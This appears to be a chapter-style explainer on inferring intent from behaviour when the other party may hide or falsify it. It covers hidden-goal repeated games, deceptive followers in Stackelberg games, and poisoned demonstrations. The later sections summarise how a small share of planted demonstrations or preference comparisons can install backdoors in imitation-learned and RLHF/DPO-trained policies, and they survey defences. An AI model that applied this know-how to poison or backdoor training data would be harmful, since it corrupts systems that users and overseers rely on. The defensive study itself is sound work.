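$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

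Each of them does best by tossing a coin to choose a place. They end up in different places half the time, and the intruder averages 1/2 when they do, so he averages 1/4 a night. If he instead goes straight to the place he wants, he averages 1/2 on the first night, while the guard is still guessing, and scores nothing after that, because the guard knows where to stand. Over three nights or more, he does better by hiding his goal.

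In the permit game, a visitor has a permit for only one of the two places and pays a fine of 1 if the guard finds him in the other. His scores are

$$\text{barred from the storeroom: }\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{barred from the gate: }\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

If he hides which permit he has, the average matrix has −1/2 in two corners, both players again choose by coin toss, and he loses 1/4 a night on average. If he instead always goes where his permit allows, the guard soon learns which permit he has but can't use that information against him, so he never pays a fine.

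| Game | Long-run score per night if he hides | If he acts openly |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 1/4 | 0 |
| Permit | −1/4 | 0 |

So a robot shouldn't assume that everyone with a secret will try to keep it. Whether they do depends on what the robot could do to them if it knew the secret, and a designer can often work that out in advance.

### Giving away part of the secret

Let $p$ be the probability that the guard assigns to one of the two goals, and $u(p)$ the value of the game if the informed player ignores what he knows. In the burglary game $u(p) = p(1-p)$, and in the permit game $u(p) = -p(1-p)$. Aumann and Maschler proved that if both sides play well, the informed player's long-run average is the *concavification* of $u$ at $p$. This is the lowest curve that never falls below $u$ and never bends upwards. The burglary curve never bends upwards, so it is its own concavification and hiding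 is best. The permit curve is below zero between its two ends, and its concavification is a straight line at zero. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) extends part of the result to payoffs other than a long-run average.

Sometimes the best strategy lies between hiding and acting openly. A third example from Aumann and Maschler has the matrices

$$\text{goal 1: }\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{goal 2: }\begin{pmatrix}-2 & 0\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

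When the two goals are equally likely, hiding is worth 0 to the informed player. Acting openly is worth 2/3 with goal 1 and −2/3 with goal 2, which also averages 0. But he can get 1/6 by revealing his goal only some of the time. If he has goal 1, he tosses a coin, and on heads he makes a distinctive opening move. If he has goal 2, he never makes that move. The guard therefore sees the move a quarter of the time and then knows that the goal is 1, so the rest of the game is worth 2/3 a round to the informed player. Otherwise, the probability of goal 1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, where hiding is still worth 0. The average is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

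The guard's probabilities are correct throughout, so in one sense nobody has deceived him. But if he had watched this opponent reveal goal 1 in several earlier contests, he might conclude that the opponent always does so, and he would then wrongly rule out goal 1 whenever the revealing move was missing.

These values are long-run averages, and a short contest can go better for the informed player, as it does on the intruder's first night. The total over $N$ rounds differs from $N$ times the long-run value by at most a constant times $\sqrt{N}$, so the difference per round shrinks as the contest goes on. The long-run values also apply only if the goal stays the same. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study the case where it can change by chance. The uninformed player's knowledge then goes out of date, and the informed player may alternate between periods of hiding and revealing.

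### Non-cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applies this theory to a learner that has to infer a reward function while competing with the person who knows it. The setup is the same as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, except that the players' interests are completely opposed. The attacker knows the intent, which determines the reward function and stays fixed. The defender, who is the learner, knows the possible intents and their prior probabilities. Both see every action and state change, but neither sees any rewards during the game.

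After each of the attacker's actions, the defender uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the attacker's intent, with the attacker's strategy as the demonstrator model. But the attacker chooses that strategy knowing how the defender will use it. In the burglary game, when the guard sees the intruder go to the storeroom, the updated probability that the intruder wants the storeroom is 1 if his strategy is to act openly and 1/2 if it is to hide his goal.

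The attacker knows his own strategy, so he can compute this update and plan with it. Zhang and colleagues work out his best strategy one stage at a time, by adding the immediate reward to the value of continuing from the new state with the new belief. The defender can't use the same solution. Suppose the guard works out that hiding is the intruder's best strategy, keeps his belief at 1/2, and tosses a coin every night. The intruder can then stop hiding and go straight to the place he wants every time. The guard never notices, because he assumes that the visits carry no information about which place the intruder wants. The intruder scores 1/2 a night, twice what he could get against a guard who played well.

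### Defending without knowing the attacker's strategy

The defender therefore needs a strategy that works whatever the attacker does. Zhang and colleagues find one by solving a second game, the *dual game*, in which the attacker chooses his own intent and receives a bonus that depends on that choice. A strategy that limits his total in this game also limits what he can earn with each intent in the original game. The defender keeps one number for each intent instead of a belief, and updates these numbers using only the actions and states it has seen.

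The burglary game has a simple strategy of this kind, which comes from an additional calculation. The guard keeps two running averages, which are what the intruder would have scored per night so far if he wanted the storeroom, and what he would have scored if he wanted the gate. Each night the guard checks which averages are above 1/4:

- If neither is, he can stand anywhere.
- If only one is, he stands at that place.
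- If both are, he chooses at random, with probabilities in proportion to how far each is above 1/4.

In the long run, this limits the intruder to an average of 1/4 a night, whichever place he wants and however he behaves. If he goes to the storeroom every night, the storeroom average rises above 1/4, and the guard goes there until the average falls again. The guard eventually spends at least three nights in four at the storeroom without ever estimating what the intruder wants.

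With this safety, the guard gains less when the pattern is sincere. If the intruder went to the storeroom ten nights in a row, a guard who trusted the pattern would stand there every night after that and reduce the intruder's score to zero. But an intruder who wanted the gate could go to the storeroom for ten nights to mislead the guard, giving up his score on those nights, and then find the gate unguarded. Which guard is better depends on how likely the intruder is to do this.

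Zhang and colleagues' own worked example shows how easy it is to overlook such a trick. A thief makes two visits, each to either a museum or a gallery, and a guard chooses one of the two places to protect each time. The thief values the museum at 2/3 and the gallery at 1/3, and gets half the value if the guard is there too. One guard relies on records from a time when the thief preferred the gallery, so he stands at the gallery both times and the thief takes 4/3 from the museum. Another guard tosses a coin to choose where to stand for the first visit, sees the thief at the museum, and stands there for the second. The thief gets 1/2 on average from the first visit and 1/3 from the second, for a total of 5/6.

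But the thief could visit the gallery first, which is worth 1/4 to him on average. If the guard also treated this visit as a sign of the thief's goal and moved to the gallery, the thief would get 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. So the thief does better by misleading this guard than by behaving as the example assumes. The guard who learns still loses less than the one with outdated records, but his strategy isn't yet safe.

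### Defending a computer network

The paper's main test simulates intruders in a computer network. An *attack graph* has a node for each condition an attacker could bring about, such as control of a particular computer, and a link for each exploit that leads from one condition to another. At every stage the attacker attempts exploits while the defender chooses which ones to block. An unblocked exploit works 80% of the time. The ten possible intents differ in how much each node is worth.

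Zhang and colleagues generated 20 random graphs for each size from 6 to 10 nodes. They compared their defender with one that used *multi-agent IRL*, which infers rewards from records of earlier play and then treats them as fixed. The attacker earned less on average against their defender. They think this is because an attacker eventually has to stop hiding his intent and pursue it. That is plausible for an attack graph, where the game ends after a few stages and the valuable node may lie behind several others. It isn't true of every contest, since the intruder in the burglary game can hide his intent forever and still score.

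The comparison favours their method because the multi-agent IRL defender prepares for an intent that generally differs from the attacker's real one, and some of the difference in results must come from that mistake. A harder test would compare their method with a defender that updates its belief during the attack but assumes that the attacker isn't hiding anything. If their method also beat that defender, the margin would show how much allowing for deception helps.

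The graphs are also small. Ten nodes already give each player 676 possible actions, and Zhang and colleagues can only approximate the solution by calculating values at selected points. The zero-sum assumption may be a bigger limitation in practice, since a thief who wants payment details doesn't gain every time the defender loses.

### Watching one patrol can teach nothing

When the two sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, the learner needs to know what the other side wants in order to influence it. In *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) study this problem in a *Stackelberg game*, where one player (the leader) commits to a policy and the other (the follower) sees it and responds. For example, rangers decide how often to patrol each part of a park, and a poacher decides where to go.

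Suppose the rangers want the poacher to go north, where there are few animals. He may avoid patrols, or he may follow them because he thinks rangers stay close to the animals. The rangers don't know which. Let $q$ be the share of patrols in the north. Going north instead of south is worth $q - 1/2$ more to a poacher who follows patrols, and $1/2 - q$ more to one who avoids them. Both types choose according to the noisy-rational formula with a temperature of 0.25.

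| Share of patrols in the north | Goes north if he avoids patrols | Goes north if he follows patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 27% | 73% |
| 100% | 12% | 88% |

If the rangers have always split their patrols evenly, they can't tell from any number of records which of the two poachers they face, because both would have behaved the same way. This matters because the best policy against one is the worst against the other. Bergerault and colleagues use a pair of games like this to prove that watching responses to one fixed policy can fail even with unlimited data. Whatever policy the leader has been following, there can be two followers who respond to it identically, even though the leader should change it in opposite ways for each. No method can then guarantee, with probability greater than one half, that the leader's loss will be below a certain level.

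The rangers can solve the problem by moving their patrols. If they put all of them in the north for one night, the poacher's choice of location changes the odds between the two explanations by a factor of 7.4. The locked gate in the courtyard left a similar gap in the robot's knowledge, but the robot had no way to close it as the rangers do.

They don't need to learn the poacher's exact reward function. They need one that is accurate enough for choosing patrols, which Bergerault and colleagues call *strategic identifiability*. They measure the remaining error by

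$$\text{loss}(\hat\mu) = \max_{\mu} J(\mu) - J(\hat\mu)$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the policy the leader chooses using the inferred reward function, and $J(\mu)$ is what the leader earns when the follower responds to policy μ according to its true reward function.

### Choosing patrols that reveal more

Their method assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and that the leader knows how noisy his choices are. It works as follows:

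1. Try a set of policies chosen in advance to cover as many features as possible.
2. Find the weights that make the responses so far most probable.
3. Work out which policy would tell the leader most about the weights that are still uncertain.
4. Commit to that policy, observe one response, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, choose the policy that would be best for the leader if the estimated weights were right.

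Step 3 uses the *Fisher information*, which measures how well an observation distinguishes between similar values of the weights. Under the noisy-rational formula, it is large when the follower is nearly indifferent between options that differ in the uncertain features. If every option has the same mix of features, or the follower is almost certain to choose a particular option, his response reveals little about the weights.

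After the initial set in step 1 and $K$ more interactions, the loss is at most of the order of $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the scale of the leader's rewards. Halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions. Bergerault and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{K}$ rate in every game, though a better choice of patrols can reduce the constant.

The initial set may be the main obstacle. The number of interactions it needs grows exponentially with the strength of the follower's preferences relative to the noise, for the same reason that careful walkers were uninformative. If the bound on that ratio rises from 2 to 4, the requirement grows by a factor of about 110. This is a worst-case requirement, though, and the method often works without it.

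In their main experiment, Bergerault and colleagues simulated Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark based on recorded elephant movements. The rangers had 23 patrol schedules, and the poacher could go to any of 23 places. He valued each place by its animals, and full patrol coverage reduced that value by two-thirds. Each method could learn from up to 1,600 of his choices, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times.

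Choosing patrols for the information they would reveal did about as well as the alternatives or better. Some of these alternatives had an unusual advantage because they observed the poacher's responses to expert patrols, which someone would have had to work out beforehand. Compared with the best of them, the new method gained little on the rangers' original objective, but it had a clearer advantage when the rangers reused the inferred reward function for ten other objectives, such as protecting different parts of the park. A short initial phase of 50 interactions made little difference. In a separate artificial game, where only one of the leader's actions revealed anything, the advantage over random probing grew with the number of useless actions.

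All these followers were simulations that responded to their true reward functions, with some noise, and the guarantee also depends on their responding this way. A real poacher who realises that the rangers are testing him may prefer to mislead them. As with the walker who hid the penalty for crossing the grass, he tends to lose least by doing so in the most revealing tests.

### A poacher who fakes his responses

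Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, show what a false answer can achieve. Rangers can patrol one of two areas, and a poacher attacks one. Black-market prices vary, so he is equally likely to be type A, who values area 1 highly, or type B, who values both areas equally. The payoffs are

| Patrol | Attack | Rangers | Poacher A | Poacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
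| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against type A, the rangers should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to him, and patrolling area 1 very slightly less makes him choose it, which gives the rangers 1/2. Against type B, they should patrol each area half the time, which gives them 0.

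To find out which type they face, they could patrol area 1 three-fifths of the time for one season. An honest A would attack area 1, and an honest B would attack area 2. But if A attacks area 2, the rangers take him for a B and switch to the even patrol. He can then attack area 1, as a B might, and earn

$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(3) = 1$$

instead of 0. The rangers earn 0 against him instead of 1/2. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help as long as he answered all of them as a B would.

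Gan and colleagues address this by choosing the responses to all the types together, as a menu. The rangers keep the three-quarters patrol for anyone who behaves like an A. For anyone who behaves like a B, they patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real B prefers area 2. An A who wants to pass for a B now has to attack area 2, which gives him a payoff of −1/3, so he is better off being honest. The change lowers the rangers' payoff against a real B by 0.005. Their average payoff is 0.2475. It would be 0.25 if every poacher were honest, and 0 if the rangers ignored the deception or used a single patrol for both types.

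This works only if the poacher has to keep pretending. If A could behave like a B during the test and then attack area 1 under the even patrol, he would still earn about 1. The rangers therefore have to keep watching after they decide which type he is. If he attacked area 1 under that patrol, they would know he isn't a B and could go back to the patrol for A.

A leader who allows for deception can earn any number of times more than one who ignores it. In another example from Gan and colleagues, a leader who ignores deception earns almost nothing, while one who allows for it earns 0.5. But deception can also help the leader. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to value cooperation more than he does persuades the leader to cooperate, and both do better than they otherwise would.

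An efficient method can find the best menu when the number of types is fixed, for example at two. But Gan and colleagues prove that unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come close to the best menu as the number of types grows, even if the follower has only three actions. This is another reason to keep the list of candidate goals short.

### Making a false answer expensive

In later work, the follower can invent a reward function instead of imitating one on the leader's list. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the choice of fake payoffs as an optimisation problem for the follower. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) reports that in security games, under mild assumptions, the follower's best fake always makes the game look zero-sum. The leader then earns only what it could guarantee against the worst possible opponent. Poacher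 B is almost exactly such a fake, since his payoffs are the rangers' with the signs reversed, except for the 0.99.

A robot that infers that its opponent's goal is exactly opposed to its own should therefore allow that he may be pretending. It can safely defend itself as if he were that hostile, because the guarantee holds whether or not he is pretending. But it may miss a better outcome, as the rangers did with poacher A.

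A player can be manipulated even if it doesn't try to infer its opponent's goal. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) considers a leader that never estimates the follower's reward function and only learns which of its own actions earn the most reward. A follower that knows the leader's rewards can choose its responses so that the leader settles on the action the follower wants. A leader can also manipulate a follower. In *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026), the leader first rewards one of the follower's actions to make it look good, then changes its own behaviour once the follower relies on that action.

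The rangers can instead make a poacher lose more by giving a false answer. During the three-fifths patrol, area 1 is worth 0.6 to poacher A and area 2 is worth −0.2, so he gives up 0.8 each season he pretends to be a B. If the rangers switch to the even patrol after one season, he gains 1 point every season from then on and is ahead after the first. If they run ten test seasons before switching, he gives up 8 points, and faking benefits him only if the even patrol lasts more than eight seasons.

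They can also wait before acting on what they have learned. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* describes a 2022 framework in which a patient leader gets truthful responses from a follower who cares less about the future than the leader does. Suppose each season matters half as much to the poacher as the one before. If the even patrol starts in the second season after a single test, it is worth 0.5 to him at the time of the test. He would give up 0.8 by lying, so he answers honestly. If each season matters nine-tenths as much as the one before, the rangers have to wait until the 24th season after the test.

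*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) points out that this kind of remedy works only if the follower discounts the future more heavily than the leader. A poacher who needs money this month may do so, but a smuggling ring that plans as far ahead as the park does is much less likely to.

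## Guarding against planted demonstrations

A saboteur can add a few false demonstrations to a mostly sound set, making them look sound so that the robot learns the wrong task. Unlike the flatmates who exaggerated on the thermostat to get a robot that served them better, the saboteur wants the robot to fail. Saboteurs also give up almost nothing by planting a false recording in the training data, and may be long gone when the robot acts on it. Poacher A, by contrast, gave up 0.8 points every season he pretended to be a B, because he had to behave like one in the park.

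### One planted walk in five

A planted demonstration makes up 20% of the evidence when there are only five demonstrations, compared with 0.1% when there are 1,000. It can also affect the conclusion by much more than its share. Suppose walking on the grass is forbidden and carries a 2-point penalty. Four honest demonstrations show people keeping to the pavement, and a fifth, which is planted, shows someone crossing the lawn. The robot's conclusion depends on how careful it assumes people are.

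| Assumed temperature | Four pavement walks | One crossing | All five together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 to 1 for "forbidden" | 4.2 to 1 for "allowed" | 2.3 to 1 for "forbidden" |
| 0.25 | 16 to 1 for "forbidden" | 1,490 to 1 for "allowed" | 93 to 1 for "allowed" |

At the lower temperature, the robot's model gives people almost no chance of crossing forbidden grass, so one crossing outweighs even ten honest walks.

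The robot can include the possibility of sabotage in its demonstrator model. Suppose it assumes a saboteur supplies one recording in ten and always shows a crossing. It would then expect crossings at least a tenth of the time even if grass is forbidden, so a single crossing can't favour "allowed" by more than 5.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.25, the five recordings together now favour "forbidden" by 2.9 to 1. The drawback is that an honest crossing also counts for less as evidence that grass is allowed.

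### Planted paths and maximum-entropy IRL

In a 2025 master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *Vulnerabilities in Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Demonstrations*, Alipanah measured how much planted paths can harm maximum-entropy IRL. This method matches the average of the demonstrators' feature totals. The tests used two grid worlds. In CliffWorld, a path lasts 10 steps, and stepping off the cliff loses 10 points. In Four Rooms, a path lasts 50 steps through narrow doorways, and stepping on the one hazardous square loses 3 points.

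Each dataset had 1,000 paths, some of them planted. The learner inferred a reward function from the whole dataset and trained a new policy on it. Alipanah scored this policy by the true reward. A similarity limit kept the average feature totals of the planted paths within a set distance of the expert's. For comparison, Alipanah also mixed in random paths under the same limit. The results are averages over 30 random seeds in CliffWorld and 24 in Four Rooms.

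When 10% of the paths were planted, they did up to roughly three times as much damage as random ones. Alipanah also compares the damage from 10% planted paths in CliffWorld to that from 50% random ones, which would suggest a ratio closer to five.

Performance held up much better in Four Rooms, falling badly only when the share of planted paths was high and the similarity limit was loose. Planted paths still did more harm than random ones, but by a smaller margin than in CliffWorld. Alipanah attributes the difference between the two tasks to Four Rooms' larger world, longer paths and milder penalty. The same share of planted data can therefore be dangerous in one task and almost harmless in another.

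A short calculation explains what the damage depends on. Let δ be the share of planted paths, and let $V_{\text{expert}}$ and $V_{\text{planted}}$ be what the expert's paths and the planted paths earn under the true reward. If the robot matches the average of the mixture exactly, it loses

$$\delta\,(V_{\text{expert}} - V_{\text{planted}}) \;\le\; \delta\,\varepsilon\,\lVert w\rVert$$

compared with learning from the expert alone. The left side follows from Alipanah's analysis. The right side is an additional step, where ε is the similarity limit and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the overall size of the true feature weights. So if an engineer has a few trusted demonstrations and rejects any contribution whose average strays too far from theirs, this limits the harm even if some planted paths get through. The trained policies didn't follow the formula exactly, but their performance often fell roughly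 in proportion to δ and ε.

The saboteur in these tests knew how the world worked, what the true reward was, and what the expert had demonstrated. Few real saboteurs would know all of this, so the results are closer to a worst case than a forecast. But the learner also had 1,000 paths to learn from. If a household robot has only five demonstrations, a single planted one contaminates 20% of them, so 10% contamination isn't possible.

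### Copied policies and preference data

Planted data can also give a robot a *backdoor*, so that it behaves normally until a signal chosen by the attacker appears. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, studied this in a simulated car-racing game. The attacker could alter the training data but couldn't see inside the policy someone else later trained on it. Once the car was driving, the attacker could make the signal appear in its camera image.

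Altering about 2.3% of the data, without changing any of the expert's recorded actions, was enough to make the policy choose the attacker's action 96% of the time when the signal was present, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. In ordinary driving, the two policies scored 839 and 841, so a normal road test would not have revealed the problem.

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, found something similar with a real robot arm. They trained it on 320 clean recordings of a simple task, then repeated the training with one or three planted recordings added. The arm succeeded about half the time in every case when the signal was absent. When the signal was present, it succeeded in 7% of attempts after one planted recording and in none after three. The signal is an unfamiliar input and reduced success to 28% even when all the training data was clean, so sabotage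 explains only part of the drop to 7%. The study covers one task, one model and one signal.

Preference data has the same weakness. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a system adopt a chosen policy. The number depends on how much honest data there is and how well it agrees with that policy. They compare RLHF, which learns a reward function first, with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. Both can keep the system close to a reference policy, such as the model it started from. As the attacker's policy gets further from the reference, DPO's pull toward the reference tends to grow stronger relative to RLHF's.

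These are theoretical bounds for an attacker who knows the environment completely and can construct whatever comparisons the attack needs. They are useful for comparing methods, but an engineer can't use them to determine how many false answers a particular product could withstand.

### Knowing where the data came from

The simplest defence is for an engineer to record who made each demonstration, when, and on which robot before any learning begins, and to sign the file so that later changes can be detected. A signature would reveal the kind of tampering in the car-racing study, where the attacker edited somebody else's recordings. It wouldn't reveal that a contributor had signed a false recording of their own, but if the engineer found out, they could use the records to remove everything else that person contributed.

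Bühler and Schutera argue that open-source robotics should treat the origin of data as a primary concern. They cite a community collection of 481 datasets with about 22,900 recordings, which people made in many places and for many reasons. It isn't known whether a handful of planted recordings would still matter in a collection of that size, or whether a saboteur would need to plant the same percentage of recordings as in a small one.

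Knowing who made each recording also lets the engineer limit each person's influence. If one person supplies 60 of 100 demonstrations and eight others supply five each, weighting people equally reduces the first person's share from 60% to 11%. This works only if one person can't register under several names.

### Weighting people by how reliable they are

If the robot has a record of who gave each demonstration, it can estimate how reliable each person is. According to *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), one of the earliest methods for this is a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which estimates the correct answers and each person's error rate together. The method starts with an initial estimate of the answers, for instance by majority vote, and calculates how often each person disagrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the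 reliable people, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

On a yes-or-no question, an answer from a person who is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while an answer from someone who is right half the time doesn't shift them. If someone is wrong 90% of the time, the robot can learn just as much by believing the opposite of what they say.

Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, applied the idea to copying. Their model gives each demonstrator $i$ an expertise ρ between 0 and 1, which can vary from one situation to another. With a fixed set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probability that the demonstrator takes action $a$ is

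$$\rho_i\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. An expertise of 1 means perfect behaviour, and 0 means choosing at random. The method estimates the policy and everyone's expertise together, and it outperformed the alternatives in 21 of 23 settings.

In one simulated world with obstacles, only one demonstrator in ten was competent and the rest acted almost at random. The method scored 0.91 out of 1, while ordinary behavioural cloning scored 0.18. The method can pick out a lone expert because demonstrators who act at random don't agree with each other, so the expert's choices are the only consistent pattern.

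But Beliaev and colleagues designed the method for unskilled demonstrators, and none of the 23 settings included a hostile one. If the nine others were saboteurs who all took the same wrong turn, the robot would probably treat them as the experts and dismiss the one honest person as random. The lowest point on the scale is also random behavior, so the robot can ignore a person who is always wrong but can't learn from their mistakes. Beliaev and Pedarsani's 2025 version for reward inference doesn't account for hostile demonstrators either.

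A saboteur can also earn the robot's trust by acting well most of the time. Suppose there are four possible actions, and someone takes the best one nine times in ten. If the robot assigns each person a single expertise level, this person gets 0.87, whether the tenth action was a harmless slip or a deliberate step off a cliff. Letting expertise vary between situations helps only if other people have demonstrated what to do near the cliff.

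### Robust averages

The robot can also use statistics that a few extreme demonstrations can't change much, which doesn't require estimating anyone's reliability. Suppose five people show it a way across the courtyard, and they step on 2, 2, 3, 2 and 9 patches of grass. Maximum-entropy IRL would fit a reward to match the mean, 3.6, which is more than any of the first four people stepped on. The median is 2, and it would still be 2 if the last person had stepped on 900 patches.

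| Patches of grass | Planted demonstrations (the nines) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 2, 9 | 1 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 3, 9, 9 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 9, 9, 9 | 3 | 6.2 | 9 |

When there are several features, taking the median of each one separately can give the wrong result. If three honest people each deliver a parcel to a different room, the median number of visits to every room is zero, and a robot that matched these medians wouldn't deliver anything.

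Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, avoid this problem by applying the median to how well a policy fits the data:

1. Divide the recorded pairs of situations and actions into small random batches.
2. Compare two candidate policies by how well each predicts the actions in every batch.
3. Find the batch where the difference between them is the median.
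4. Use that batch to improve both policies, then divide the data again and repeat.

If a share ε of the pairs is false, each batch can have at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$ pairs. This gives at least three batches for every false pair, so false pairs can spoil at most a third of the batches, and the median stays close to what sound data would give. A batch can have up to three pairs if 10% of pairs are false, but only one if 20% are.

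In a simulated control task, the method's performance barely changed as the share of false data rose to 20%, while ordinary behavioural cloning got much worse. The guarantee holds only if less than half the data is false. Even then, there is an error that grows with the false share and doesn't disappear as the robot collects more data.

### Looking for demonstrations that don't belong

Another option is to find and remove suspicious demonstrations. In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues do this with only a handful of demonstrations and no simulator. Their method gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1, chosen so that the demonstrations it relies on are as consistent as possible with one another. They report that it outperformed existing methods in simulation and in teaching a real robot to make tea.

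They call the bad demonstrations "adversarial" but mostly mean honest mistakes, such as a tired person forgetting to put water in the cup. In their simulated tests, the bad demonstrations did the opposite of what the expert would do, which makes them much easier to notice than close imitations of the expert.

The user also has to tell the method how many demonstrations are trustworthy, and a wrong number can make it keep the planted ones. A simplified version of the method keeps that many demonstrations, choosing the ones most similar to each other. If three honest people step on 2, 3 and 4 patches of grass, and two planted recordings both show 9, the method keeps 2, 3 and 4 when the user says three are trustworthy. But when the user cautiously says two, it keeps the two 9s because they match exactly.

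Alipanah also tried to detect planted paths by training a neural network to compress each path into a short list of numbers, then checking whether the planted paths formed a separate group. They clearly did in Four Rooms, but in CliffWorld, where planted paths did more damage, they overlapped with the expert's. Even in Four Rooms, the paths under the tightest limits were closest to the expert's, and four of the seven limits in this test were looser than any in the damage experiments. The evidence consists of plots coloured to show which paths were planted, which a defender wouldn't know, and the thesis gives no rate of false alarms.

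*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes a defence that works while the robot is running. It uses clean demonstrations to learn which parts of the camera image matter for the task, then removes anything suspicious it finds elsewhere in the image before the policy acts. An engineer therefore still needs some demonstrations from a trusted source. Bühler and Schutera report that adapted general defences have not been good enough against backdoors in robots that follow written instructions, and they consider the problem unsolved.

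### When most of the evidence is planted

In the last row of the median table, three of the five demonstrations are planted, and the median is further from the honest answer than the mean is. No rule that uses only the recordings can reliably fix this. The numbers 2, 2, 9, 9 and 9 could come from two honest people and three saboteurs, or from three honest people and two saboteurs. Such a rule gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Estimating expertise or looking for outliers doesn't help either, because both methods start from the pattern shared by most of the demonstrations.

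Planted demonstrations can also be a majority in one situation while making up a tiny share of the whole dataset. Suppose the robot has 98 honest recordings from the daytime, and a saboteur adds two from the night. These are only 2% of the data, but they are all the robot has seen of how people behave at night. Similarly, backdoors need so little planted data because the saboteur's signal never appears in an honest recording. A reward function with only a few features may offer some protection. If none of the features depends on darkness, the robot has to apply the same weights at night as during the day. Neither of the two backdoor studies tested this, because both used robots that copy actions.

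With a single demonstrator, the robot can't compare the recordings with anyone else's. If one person supplies all five recordings and steps on nine patches of grass in each, the recordings are consistent and the median is 9, whether or not the person is honest. If the owner then records one walk of her own and steps on two patches, the robot has good reason to doubt the other five recordings, but only because it has grounds outside the recordings for trusting her.

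## Testing the assumption about the demonstrator before acting

Some demonstrations reveal the demonstrator's intent. Someone who walks back and forth over the same safe tiles is probably teaching, and someone who takes 18 steps to reach a place 10 steps away may be hiding something. But a careful concealer or saboteur acts like any other demonstrator, and in that case the robot needs evidence beyond the recordings to decide how far to trust its demonstrator model.

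### When more demonstrations don't help

Suppose the courtyard robot's owner wants it to be at least 95% sure that walking on the grass is forbidden before it starts turning back anyone who does so. The robot starts at even odds and watches one man cross the courtyard five times, always on the pavement. A literal walker would stay on the pavement for all five crossings if the grass is forbidden, and would do so one time in 32 if it is allowed. A robot that assumes the man is literal therefore puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 32/33, or about 97%.

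Now suppose there is a 10% chance that he is a concealer, who keeps to the pavement whatever the rule is. After $n$ pavement walks, the robot should conclude

$$P(\text{allowed} \mid n \text{ walks}) = \frac{0.9 \cdot 2^{-n} + 0.1}{1 + 0.9 \cdot 2^{-n} + 0.1}$$

The probability that walking on the grass is allowed is 11% after five walks and 9.2% after ten, and it can never go below 0.1/1.1, or 9.1%. Further walks rule out a literal man on a lawn that is open to everyone, but they can't rule out a concealer on the same lawn, because he walks exactly as people do when grass is forbidden. *Forbidden* therefore stays ten times as probable as *allowed, with a concealer*, as it was at the start. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an online essay, makes the same point about theories in physics. If two theories always make the same predictions, no data will change their relative probability.

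The walks don't expose the concealer either. They raise the probability that the man is one from 10% to at most 18%.

To get the probability of "allowed" down to 5%, the robot has to start with less than a 1/19 (about 5.3%) chance that the demonstrator is a concealer. Lowering that chance from 10% to below 1/19 takes evidence that is more than twice as likely to come from a literal person as from a concealer. If the evidence favours "literal" by 4 to 1, the chance of a concealer falls to 2.7%, and six pavement walks are then enough.

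Watching different people also helps. If five people each take the pavement once, and each has a separate 10% chance of being a concealer, the probability that grass is allowed falls to 4.8% and keeps falling as more people do the same. But if they all keep to the pavement for the same hidden reason, such as a guard they can see and the robot can't, the probability again stops falling at a limit.

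### Separating what people want from how they pursue it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that the robot can't work out both the man's type and his goal from behaviour alone, however much data it has. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner* (a demonstrator model), which turns the reward function into actions and includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. Even a learner that knows exactly what the person would do in every situation can't identify the reward function, because for any reward function some planner would produce the same behaviour.

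At least three explanations fit the man on the pavement, or anyone else:

- He wants nothing and follows a fixed habit.
- He wants to take exactly the steps he takes, and always does what he wants most at that moment.
- He wants to avoid exactly the steps he takes, and always does what he wants least.

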